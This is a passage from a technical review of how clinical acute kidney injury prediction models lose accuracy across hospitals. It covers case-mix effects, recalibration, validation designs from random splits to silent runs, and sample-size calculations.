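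An increase of 0.09 is larger than the loss in many of the transfer studies, and it came from relabeling the same database. It doesn't show that the second model was better for patients, because the team changed the label after seeing which patients the model got wrong, and the new rule also changed which patients they excluded for having AKI on the first day. In the original version, about 64% of the patients had no earlier creatinine result, so their labels depended on an assumed eGFR of 75. Some of those labels could have been wrong where the model was right.

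False labels can't explain every loss, because they limit any model tested on them, including one trained locally. At Michigan, a locally trained model predicted stage 2 or worse far better than the veterans' model did on the same labels, so the veterans' model had missed something real about them. The losses in mild AKI are harder to judge. In the three systems that Churpek and colleagues tested, the model's AUROC for dialysis within 48 hours, an outcome that doesn't depend on a baseline, was 0.95 or 0.96. Its one clear loss outside Chicago was for any AKI, the outcome most exposed to false rises.

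Even a large gain from local training can come partly from the model learning how the hospital sets baselines, as well as how kidney injuries develop in the hospital's patients. If the hospital back-calculates missing baselines from an assumed eGFR of 75, the refitted model will learn to assign high risk to people with long-standing CKD who have no earlier results on file. Its AUROC will rise, and doctors will receive more alerts about patients whose kidney function has not changed.

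## How a different patient mix changes accuracy, predicted risks and alerts

Differences in patients' age, sex, other illnesses and severity can change how well a model ranks patients at a new hospital, whether its predicted risks are right, and what share of its alerts are correct. These effects are easy to confuse, and a hospital that mistakes one for another may change a model unnecessarily.

### Ranking patients who are alike

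Patients are easier to rank by risk when their risks differ widely. Suppose a model sorts patients into three groups, with AKI risks of 2%, 10% and 40%, and these risks are exactly right at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Training hospital | Hospital with similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 2% risk | 500 | 50 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 300 | 870 |
| Patients at 40% risk | 200 | 80 |
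| AKI cases | 120 | 120 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The AUROC is 0.20 lower at the second hospital, although the model predicts every patient's risk correctly at both hospitals and the event rate is the same. Most patients at the second hospital have a 10% risk, so the model has little basis for ranking them. Refitting it on the same three groups would not raise the AUROC.

*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) found the same effect in simulations with a single input. Reducing the input's spread by a quarter, without changing its effect on the outcome, lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. In another simulation, the patients were more varied and the input had a weaker effect than in the model. The AUROC stayed at 0.92, but a correct model would have reached 0.96, so an unchanged AUROC does not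 show that a model is still correct.

To separate the two effects, Nieboer and colleagues use a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic. An evaluator simulates an outcome for each patient at the new hospital, using the model's predicted risk as the probability, then calculates the AUROC and repeats both steps at least 100 times. The average is the AUROC the model would have if its predicted risks were correct. In the table, it is 0.62 for the second hospital, matching the observed AUROC, so the fall comes entirely from the difference in patients.

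The benchmark is the AUROC a model would reach in a new group of patients if its weights were correct for them. It has been tested on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. The model's AUROC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied its data and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of these it was 0.68 against a benchmark of 0.69, so it was lower than in the original trial because the patients were more alike. In another it was 0.69 against a benchmark of 0.77, and refitting raised it to 0.73, so the model's weights were wrong for those patients. The same comparison could show how much of the fall in DeepAKI's AUROC between Boston and Nanjing came from the range of patients.

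### When the event rate changes

If AKI is rarer at a new hospital, a model may predict too much of it. The prior-odds correction adjusts each prediction using only the two event rates:

new odds = model's odds × (event odds at the new hospital ÷ event odds in training),

where odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose 12% of the training patients had AKI and 4% of the new hospital's patients do. The event odds are 0.136 and 0.042, so the correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.306. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.429, which become 0.131, or a risk of about 12%. This is a new intercept, as in recalibration, but the hospital needs to know only its AKI rate and not which patients had AKI.

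The correction is valid if the hospitals differ only in the proportion of patients who develop AKI, while the characteristics of patients with AKI, and of those without it, are the same at both. It is wrong if AKI is rarer because the patients are younger or healthier and the model already accounts for that. The table shows the three-group model applied to two hospitals where 40 of 1,000 patients develop AKI.

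| | Fewer high-risk patients | Same kinds of patients, fewer with AKI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a 2% risk | 900 | 538 |
| Patients given a 10% risk | 60 | 304 |
| Patients given a 40% risk | 40 | 158 |
| Cases the model predicts | 40 | 104 |
| Cases predicted after the correction | 14 | 40 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The first hospital should use the model without the correction, because the correction would make it predict 14 cases when 40 occur. The second hospital needs the correction. A hospital can tell which situation it is in by adding up the model's predicted risks and comparing the total with the number of cases, but not from the event rate alone.

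The two columns match a distinction in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024). In a typical prognosis, the inputs cause the outcome, as when age and diabetes contribute to a later heart attack. If a hospital has older patients, age still affects heart attack risk in the same way, so the predicted risks stay correct but the AUROC changes. In a typical diagnosis, the disease causes the inputs, as when pneumonia causes a fever. If a hospital has fewer pneumonia cases, those patients still have fevers just as often, so the AUROC stays the same but the predicted risks need correcting.

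AKI models predict from factors that help cause the injury, such as age and harmful drugs, and from its effects, such as a creatinine that has begun to rise. Neither their AUROC nor their calibration is therefore sure to hold when the patient mix changes.

Van Amsterdam tested the theory's prediction about AUROC on 1,170 external validations of 342 heart-disease models, but had no data to test its prediction about calibration. As the theory predicts, the relative change in AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam also argues that a model passes a harder test when only one of its AUROC and calibration changes than when neither does, because stability in both suggests that the hospitals were too alike. This is a sensible warning about easy tests, although he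 notes that changes in the patient mix can sometimes cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a set of AKI models whose AUROC stayed at about 0.75 over time, while the AKI rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the models increasingly overestimated risk. The prior-odds correction for that fall multiplies the predicted odds by 0.79, which lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%.

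*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Silesian intensive-care registry, calls this kind of change "level drift", as opposed to "structural drift", in which the inputs' weights change and the model needs refitting. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between eras, but the changes partly cancelled out, and a model fitted to earlier patients needed only a new intercept for later ones. A difference in one input's effect at a new hospital is therefore not enough reason to refit the whole model.

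### Alerts at different event rates

Suppose an alert fires for 80% of the patients who will develop AKI (its sensitivity) and does not fire for 85% of the others (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at three event rates, the lowest of which is NorthShore's rate of stage 2 or worse AKI.

| Event rate | Cases | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
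| 12% | 120 | 96 | 132 | 42% |
| 4% | 40 | 32 | 144 | 18% |
| 1.4% | 14 | 11 | 148 | 7% |

When the rate falls from 12% to 4%, staff receive about a quarter fewer alerts, but two thirds fewer correct ones. To bring the PPV back to 42% while still catching 80% of cases, the model would need a specificity of about 95%, which it can't reach without ranking patients better.

This arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and whether they do depends on why the AKI rate fell. At a threshold of 25%, the three-group model flags everyone with a predicted risk of 40%. At the hospital with fewer high-risk patients, it flags 40 people, 16 of whom develop AKI. The PPV is 40%, the same as at the training hospital, but the model misses 24 of the 40 cases, so its sensitivity drops from 67% to 40%. At the hospital with the same kinds of patients but less AKI, the model flags 158 people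 and catches 67% of cases, but its PPV is only 17%. The prior-odds correction would bring everyone's predicted risk there below 25%, so the model would raise no alerts unless the hospital chose a lower threshold.

The Chicago model's results fall between these patterns. At NorthShore, where the event rate was lower, the model's sensitivity and PPV both fell. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Chicago values, the PPV would have been about 13% instead of 15%. By contrast, the Korean recurrent network's specificity dropped sharply in Boston, where it flagged most patients.

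### Predicting which hospital a patient came from

A hospital that sees a lower AUROC needs to know whether its patients are different or whether patients with the same characteristics develop AKI at a different rate there. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) first measure how different the patients are. They pool the patients from both places and fit a "membership model", a logistic regression that uses the risk model's inputs and the outcome to predict which place each patient came from. If the membership model's AUROC is close to 0.5, the two groups are practically the same, and if it is close to 1, they barely overlap.

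They tested a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, that they had developed on 1,295 primary-care patients. The last two columns of the table show the prior-odds correction, calculated here from the event rates alone, and the change in odds needed to match the patients' actual outcomes.

| Patients | Clot rate | Membership AUROC | Model's AUROC | Prior-odds correction | Correction needed |
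|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22% | – | 0.79 | – | – |
| Primary care, first group | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | × 0.68 | × 0.59 |
| Primary care, second group | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | × 0.53 | × 0.95 |
| Secondary care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | × 1.06 | × 1.90 |

Patients in the first group were almost indistinguishable from the development patients, so this test mainly showed that the original result could be repeated. The prior-odds correction would have been roughly right for them. Clots were rarer in the second group, but the model already predicted this from the patients' characteristics, so the correction would have nearly halved odds that were about right. The secondary-care patients had clots about as often as the development patients, but their odds of a clot were almost twice what the model predicted. Debray and colleagues attribute this to predictors missing from the model.

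The model's AUROC rose in the two groups that differed most from the development patients, because their predicted risks were more spread out. From this, Debray and colleagues judge that the model transfers reasonably well, though it needed a new intercept and slope in secondary care. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* interprets the two AUROCs together in the same way, taking high values for both to mean that the model still ranked patients well when they clearly differed from the development patients.

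*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, repeats the recommendation to measure how closely the two patient groups are related. Doing this properly requires individual records from both hospitals, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's predicted log-odds. Others can then at least compare the level and spread of predicted risk.

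A membership model could also identify one hospital's patients almost perfectly just because that hospital rounds blood pressure to the nearest ten, even if the rounding made no difference to AKI predictions. Song's discrepancy measure partly avoids this problem by weighting each input by its importance to the risk model.

### Splitting a fall into its causes

The membership model's output can also make the old hospital's patients resemble the new hospital's. Each old patient receives the weight

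weight = (chance of being from the new hospital ÷ chance of being from the old one) × (old patients ÷ new patients),

where the chances come from a membership model that does not use the outcome. These are the weights that Ploddi and colleagues describe for training a model, but an evaluator can also use them to test one.

At the hospital with fewer high-risk patients, the weights would be 1.8 for training patients at 2% risk and 0.2 for the others. This weighting lowers the AUROC among the training patients from 0.82 to 0.74. If the new hospital observes 0.74, the change in patients explains the whole loss. If it observes 0.66, that change explains half, and the rest comes from a different relation between inputs and AKI. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes this kind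 of weighting for the AUROC. The matching of women in Michigan was a rough version of this, based on four averages.

Weighting is unreliable when the old hospital has very few patients of some kind. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the hospitals only on a shared population, made up mostly of patients who are common at both. If p is how common a type of patient is at the old hospital and q how common it is at the new one, its share of this population is proportional to

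p × q ÷ (p + q).

In the example below, the error is the percentage of patients a model classifies wrongly.

| Patients | Share, old hospital | Share, new hospital | Share, shared population | Error, old hospital | Error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 80% | 40% | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| CKD | 20% | 40% | 33% | 30% | 40% |
| Kidney transplant | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 50% |

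The model's overall error is 14% at the old hospital and 30% at the new one. The method goes from one to the other in three steps:

1. Giving the old hospital's patients the shared mix raises the error from 14% to 16.7%. This part of the loss comes from having more of the patients who were already hard to predict.
2. Switching to the new hospital's outcomes, with the same mix, raises it to 20%. This part comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcome.
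3. Moving from the shared mix to the new hospital's real mix raises it to 30%. This part comes mainly from the transplant patients, whom the old hospital never saw.

Developers can address the first part by giving more weight to CKD patients when they retrain on the old records. The second may require labelled cases from the new hospital or an input that the model lacks, and the third requires records of transplant patients. In practice there are too many types of patient to list, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which hospital a patient came from and use its output as the weights.

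In their experiments with census data, the method pointed to the right fix. A model that predicted employment was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in how the inputs relate to employment, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the loss to people unlike those in the training data, and training on all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

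The Maryland result shows why a "changed relation" doesn't have to mean that the disease behaves differently. An input the model never received, such as the reason for admission, or a different rule for baseline creatinine can also change the relation.

Other methods break down the loss in performance in more detail. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it among several simultaneous changes, such as a new age distribution and a new relation between age and a blood test. They use Shapley values, which average each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups with large losses that an overall average hides. It requires an expert to decide beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting.

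When several things change together, updating only a model's intercept may not be enough. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* simulated simultaneous changes in patients, event rate and the effect of one input. Models with only a new intercept had a calibration slope of about 0.75, where 1 is ideal, so their predictions were still too extreme. Updating the slope as well brought the typical calibration slope to between 0.95 and 1.00, but it varied widely between simulated datasets.

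Developers can leave out an input that they expect to behave differently at a new hospital. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, tested this on AKI with about 24,000 patients from MIMIC-III. They removed half of the women from the training data, lowering their share from 40% to 25%, and deleted the urea result for half of the test patients to imitate a hospital that orders the test less often. Models trained without urea were significantly more precise on the altered patients than models that used it. Adding a constraint to even out error rates between women and men cut the largest gap in those rates by 47% and reduced precision by only 0.8%. But all the patients came from one database, and part of the advantage may reflect how the team filled in the missing urea values.

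### Estimating performance without all the outcomes

Before a hospital installs a model, it may have the model's inputs for its patients but no reliable outcomes. Even the original hospital's outcomes can be incomplete, because staff discover a high creatinine only if they order the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) estimates a model's error at a new hospital when both problems are present.

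They first use old patients with known outcomes to learn how large the model's error tends to be for each kind of patient. They then average those expected errors over the new hospital's patients. Finally, they correct the average using the old patients whose real errors differed from the expected ones. In this step an old patient counts for more if similar patients are common at the new hospital or rarely had the test. The method rests on four assumptions:

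- Among old patients with the same inputs, staff's decision to order the test was unrelated to the outcome.
- Patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the old hospital had some chance of getting the test.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on American intensive-care units in the eICU database. The training data came from hospital 208, whose patients were about average in age and race. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 had more white patients, and hospital 283 had older patients and more patients whose ethnicity was unknown or recorded as "other". The first experiment used real patients and simulated outcomes, so that the team knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to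 have a known outcome.

The new method had the least bias at all three hospitals that differed from hospital 208. A method that corrected only for the change in patients was biased at all three, and its bias grew as testing became more selective. The new method's advantage in total error, which includes random variation, was less consistent. Correcting only for the change in patients did about as well at hospital 443, correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at hospital 199, and the results for hospital 283 were too uncertain to rank the methods.

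The second experiment used real laboratory results, including troponin and blood oxygen, from tests that clinicians had ordered for only some patients. For BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, the new method gave significantly higher estimates of the model's error at hospitals 443 and 199 than the uncorrected estimate from hospital 208. The true error is unknown because the missing tests were never done, so the experiment shows that the correction changes the estimate but not that the corrected estimate is right. None of the outcomes was AKI.

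The team also ran simulations that violated each assumption in turn. The method still worked when some kinds of patient were rarely tested and when the old and new patients overlapped less. It became biased when an unrecorded factor, such as a nurse's impression that a patient looks ill, influenced both testing and outcome, or when the same inputs led to a different risk at the new hospital. A hospital can't check for either problem from the records the method uses, and the DeepAKI and vancomycin examples suggest that the second is common. The estimate is best read as the error to expect if only the patients change.

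### Patients with no counterpart

All of these methods fail for patients at the new hospital who have no counterpart at the old one. If the old hospital never treated transplant patients, reweighting its records can't represent them, because there are no transplant records to weight. Van Amsterdam's proof that calibration survives a change in patients and Ulichney and Coston's fourth assumption both exclude this case. Cai and colleagues' method allows it and counts the resulting loss in performance separately, but it can't show whether the model fails because transplant patients are harder to predict or because their inputs mean something different.

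Weighting works almost as badly when the old hospital has only a few patients of a type that is common at the new one. Suppose 20 of the old hospital's 10,000 patients have an eGFR below 30, compared with 10% of patients at the new hospital. Each of the 20 then receives a weight of 50, and the estimate for a tenth of the new hospital's patients depends on them. The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 10,000 to about 1,700. If one of the 20 developed AKI, the estimated rate in this group would be 5%, and if two did, it would be 10%.

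Comparing the hospitals' patients one characteristic at a time can miss groups that the old data barely cover. The veterans' records include women, people in their thirties and people with liver failure, but they may contain hardly any women in their thirties with liver failure, whom a referral hospital like Michigan's would treat. A membership model can find such combinations if it allows inputs to interact, which a plain logistic regression does not. The new hospital can then list the patients whose predicted probability of belonging to it is close to 1 and report the risk model's accuracy without them. The old hospital's data cannot reliably show whether the risk model is more or less accurate for the listed patients, so the new hospital has to record their outcomes.

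## Which validation designs reveal a loss of performance before deployment

A hospital can test a model in several ways before any doctor sees an alert. The weakest tests reuse the developers' own records, and the strongest computes scores from live data but hides them from staff. The table lists six designs from weakest to strongest, with the differences between hospitals that each can reveal.

| Design | Age and sex | Event rate | Baseline kidney function | Coding | Care practice | Live-data timing |
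|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the developers' records | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Later years at the same hospital | Slow changes | Changes over time | Slow changes | Only if codes change | Changes over time | No |
| Each hospital left out in turn | Within the network's range | Within the network's range | Within the network's range | Partly | Partly | No |
| Past records at the target hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
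| Simulated monitoring at the target hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Silent run at the target hospital | With enough patients | With enough patients | With enough patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Tests on the developers' own records

In a random split, developers fit the model to most of their patients and test it on the rest. The test reveals whether the model has memorised chance patterns, because those patterns don't recur in new patients. But the test patients come from the same wards, years and record software as the training patients, so a model that has learned local staff habits scores well on both groups.

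Van Calster and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a deep-learning model detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the type of scanner and the priority of the order. Most of the model's apparent performance came from who the patients were and how the hospital handled them, which the random split did not reveal.

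Developers can also train on earlier years and test on later ones. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) fitted seven models to 2003 admissions at VA hospitals and tested each on the next nine years. As mentioned earlier, their AUROC held steady while they increasingly overestimated risk. By the last year, a model that still predicted the 2003 rate would have predicted about a quarter more cases than occurred.

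Overestimation grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found the same general pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission, although one regression that penalised large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to update a model when its performance starts to shift quickly, not only every year or two.

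A model's calibration can drift severely without a drop in its AUROC. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, predicted a death rate of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the observed rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and the observed rate was 2.8%, so its prediction had risen from 1.4 to 2.7 times the observed rate. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

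Drift isn't inevitable, however. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for AKI, sepsis and delirium over several years, and their AUROCs were stable. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change how useful the models were for decisions. A test on later years can only detect changes that have already reached the developers' hospital, so it doesn't show how a model would perform at a hospital where staff have always worked differently.

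### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers with records from many hospitals can leave each one out of training in turn and test on it, as Rockenschaub and colleagues did with their four sources. Statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. It produces one result per hospital, and the spread of the results is as important as their average. To estimate how the model will do at the next hospital, developers calculate a 95% prediction interval:

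average ± t × √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation between hospitals after removing chance variation, e is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2. Suppose 20 hospitals have an average AUROC of 0.82, with s at 0.04 and e at 0.01. The confidence interval for the average is 0.80 to 0.84, but the prediction interval for a new hospital is 0.73 to 0.91. A brochure that gave only the first range would make the model look far more dependable than it is.

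Prediction intervals from real data can be even wider. Van Calster and colleagues report a test of a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so at a new hospital the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

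Unless developers first remove chance variation, small hospitals make the spread in performance between hospitals look larger than it is. They probably inflated the spread among the VA hospitals in the Michigan study.

Testing on hospitals left out of training can also show good ranking but poor calibration. Ploddi and colleagues describe an experiment by Reps, who trained a regression model on each of five health databases, combined the models from four and tested the combination on the fifth database. Combining models improved the ranking of patients in the unseen database, but the predicted risks were still poorly calibrated.

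This design also understates coding problems. Developers must first convert every hospital's records to one format, and in doing so they find and fix errors like the lost vancomycin code. Records from a new hospital outside the network haven't had these repairs.

### Tests at the hospital that will use the model

The receiving hospital can run the model on its own past records. This is the first design that includes its actual patients, drug codes and testing habits. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's model this way and found that it performed worse than the vendor had reported.

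A test on past records can still give the model data that would not have been available at the time. The man with pneumonia had a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL on Monday and 1.1 on Tuesday. A nurse drew his blood at six each morning, and the laboratory reported the result at half past seven. If the database files the result under six o'clock, the test will use Tuesday's 1.1 in Tuesday's six o'clock score. On the ward, that score would still use Monday's 1.0, and the rise would first appear in the noon score, so the test overstates the model's warning time by six hours.

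Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 150 acute kidney injury models published up to April 2021. They judged that 34 of these models used some inputs that were unavailable, or probably unavailable, at the moment of prediction. Testing on a random split, a later period or a left-out hospital would not reveal this problem, because the test data contain the same unavailable inputs.

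Simulated monitoring reduces the problem. The hospital replays each past stay in order, releases every result at the time the laboratory reported it, and recalculates the risk every few hours. It can then determine how many alerts staff would have received and how early. Lee and colleagues' simulation reversed the ranking of their three networks. The replay depends on accurate time stamps, but many archives record when the blood was drawn and not when the result arrived.

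Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, trained separate transformer models for AKI, sepsis and delirium on the records of each of three German hospitals. They connected the models to the live record systems in the first half of 2021. The software stored every request it received, with exactly the data available at that moment. The team could then run one hospital's model on another hospital's stored requests to see how it would have performed there, without installing it.

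In their own hospitals, the models performed almost as well on live data as on past records, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.948, and the AKI models did equally well on both. Performance fell much more, to an average AUROC of 0.863, when each hospital's stored requests were run through the other hospitals' models. The largest drop, 0.205, occurred when an AKI model from a specialist heart and diabetes centre was applied to patients at a general hospital in Stuttgart.

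Two features of the study make these numbers look better. The main AUROCs come from scores on the day of discharge, when the record is almost complete. At the end of the first day, when a warning would be useful, the live average was 0.831. The team also labelled patients by their discharge codes instead of their creatinine results, so a local model could score higher by learning local coding habits. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus, a vendor whose tool trains a separate model for each hospital, and they conclude that hospitals should take this approach.

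### Silent runs

Youssef and colleagues recommend a silent run before a model goes live. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as prospective testing in the intended setting that doesn't affect patient care. McCradden and colleagues list "shadow trial" as another name for it. A silent run can reveal a delayed laboratory feed, a missing drug list or test results in the wrong units. It also records outcomes before staff responses to alerts can change them.

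Hospitals have little guidance on how to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers there found wide variation in how teams conduct these trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an early outcome linked to the one doctors care about, so that a short trial can still be informative. For acute kidney injury, a rise in creatinine within 48 hours would be a suitable early outcome, because dialysis is too rare to be a useful measure over a few months.

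Prospective results for acute kidney injury (AKI) models are scarce. Bakhit and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues' boosted-tree model for intensive care had an AUROC of 0.84 on prospective patients, compared with 0.86 on past patients, both where it was developed and elsewhere. *Prospective Validation of AKI Prediction*, a registered study that aims to follow 800 patients without intervening, was still recruiting in April 2026.

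The table compares pairs of tests on the same models.

| Model | Weaker test | AUROC | Stronger test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's random forest, any AKI | Held-out patients | 0.91 | Same hospital, later year | 0.85 |
| Epic's AKI model | Vendor's validation | 0.85 | Past records at Mass General Brigham | 0.76 |
| German models, three conditions | Past records, own hospital | 0.948 | Live data, own hospital | 0.942 |
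| Same German models | Live data, own hospital | 0.942 | Stored live data, other hospitals | 0.863 |
| Liang's intensive-care model | Past patients | 0.86 | Prospective patients | 0.84 |

In this small sample, changing the hospital or year lowers AUROC more than moving from past records to live patients. If that holds generally, a careful test on the target hospital's past records will reveal most of the loss in ranking, and the silent run is mainly a check on the data feed. But all five comparisons use AUROC, so they can't show whether calibration holds on live data.

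The closest recent AKI example to a silent run comes from the University of Chicago. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, ran the Chicago model on live data and displayed its scores to researchers on a dashboard. The software also wrote the scores into the patient record, where ward staff could in principle have found them. The researchers then used the scores to select 180 patients with a predicted risk of at least 1% and no AKI for a randomised trial, and sent a kidney specialist to half of them within six hours.

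The trial found no benefit from the early visits. Stage 2 or worse AKI developed in 19% of the patients who had an early visit and 13% of those who had usual care, a difference that chance could explain. Ward teams were less likely to follow the advice from the early visits. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since it could reliably detect only a reduction of 62% or more in stage 2 AKI. Only 16 of the 180 patients had a predicted risk above 5.7%, the threshold in the model's earlier validation, so the trial is weak evidence about the patients with the highest predicted risk.

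A silent run can't test what this trial tested, because no one acts on the scores. It also can't measure whether alerts tell staff anything they don't already know. Sun and colleagues collected 134 responses to live AKI alerts in Stuttgart. Users called 34% of the alerts useful and 28% false, and for the other 38% they already knew about the risk.

### How far developers have tested their models

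In a review published in October 2026, Bakhit and colleagues searched for models that predict acute kidney injury 24 or 48 hours ahead. They found 13 studies published from 2021 onwards, covering about 623,000 admissions. The AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 in internal tests and from 0.58 to 0.87 in external ones. Seven studies reported both, and in five of these the internal result was at least as high as every external one.

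Five of the 13 studies reviewed by Bakhit and colleagues had only an internal test. One of these reported the highest AUROC of the 13, 0.993, but the reviewers rated it at high risk of bias because it didn't describe its patients and an AUROC that high suggested overfitting. Only two studies formally assessed calibration. Zhang's random forest was well calibrated at every site, while Huang's Taiwanese neural network overestimated risk. One study included prospective patients, and none tested whether acting on the alerts helped anyone.

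These figures probably make the field look a little better than it is, because the reviewers took the best model from each study. They may also undercount live testing, since the 13 studies don't include Alfieri and colleagues' run in three intensive-care units.

Developers now test models outside their own hospital more often than they did for the models Feng and colleagues reviewed, but they check calibration no more often. Of the 150 older models, 24% had an external validation and 21% had a calibration plot. Of the 13 newer models, eight had an external, later-period or prospective test, and two had a formal calibration assessment. The two reviews chose studies by different rules, so the comparison is rough. Still, developers most often leave out calibration, which failed in the VA models and in EuroSCORE while the AUROC stayed level.

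TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, sets out what studies of prediction models should report, whether the models use regression or machine learning. Under the checklist, researchers should justify the number of patients, describe how the test data differ from the training data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including in important subgroups. Following it doesn't ensure a better test, but a hospital can use it to see which results a vendor has left out.

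### A protocol for the receiving hospital

A hospital could combine the stronger designs as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, it fixes the model version, the outcome, the rule for baseline creatinine, the alert threshold and the results that would stop the installation.
2. It replays one or two years of its own past stays, releases each result at the time the laboratory reported it, and leaves out scores from patients who have already reached the stage in question.
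3. It reports results separately for any AKI, stage 2 or worse, stage 3 and dialysis. Within each, it separates women from men, and patients with a baseline eGFR of 60 or more from those at 30 to 59 and those below 30. For every group it gives the number of cases, the AUROC, the ratio of observed to predicted cases and the calibration slope.
4. At the intended threshold, it reports the PPV, the share of cases caught, the typical warning time and the number of alerts per day.
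5. It repeats step 3 with a second rule for baseline creatinine.
6. It runs the model silently on current patients and compares the results with those from the replay.

The separate stages matter because the veterans' model ranked Michigan patients well for any AKI but badly for stage 2 or worse. Step 5 tests the AKI label by changing only the baseline rule. If the AUROC changes a lot, the hospital should settle its definition of AKI before it blames the model. About one of the 20 groups in step 3 will fall outside its 95% range by chance, so the hospital should decide in advance which groups could stop the installation.

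A vendor could accurately report very different numbers of alerts per day for the same model, depending on whether repeat alerts are counted. In a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the model in the earlier example, whose alerts were correct 18% of the time at a 4% event rate, would flag about 3,500 patients, or ten a day. If the software repeats the alert every six hours and a typical patient stays above the threshold for two days, staff would receive 77 alerts a day.

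The hospital can also use the results to decide whether to recalibrate, refit or reject the model. Recalibration is appropriate if only the predicted risks are wrong, and refitting or rejection if the AUROC is well below Nieboer's benchmark for the hospital's patient mix. If the model performs well in the replay but not in the silent run, the hospital should check the data feed first.

### How many patients a subgroup needs

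A common rule of thumb is to validate a model on at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, prefer to calculate the required sample size for each model and setting. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed event rate varied by chance from 0 to about 30% across the tests.

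Their method sets a target precision for each measure and takes the largest of the resulting sample sizes. Suppose a hospital wants to check the prediction of stage 2 or worse AKI among patients with a baseline eGFR below 60. It expects 3% of them to have the outcome and hopes for an AUROC of 0.85. For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the formula is

patients = (1 − φ) ÷ (φ × SE²),

where φ is the event rate and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. To estimate the ratio to within about 25% either way, SE must be 0.114, which gives about 2,500 patients.

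For the AUROC, called C here, the method finds the number of patients N at which the standard error is small enough:

SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × ((1 − C) ÷ (2 − C) + C ÷ (1 + C))] ÷ (N² × φ(1 − φ)).

A margin of ±0.05 needs an SE of 0.0255, and so about 2,000 patients.

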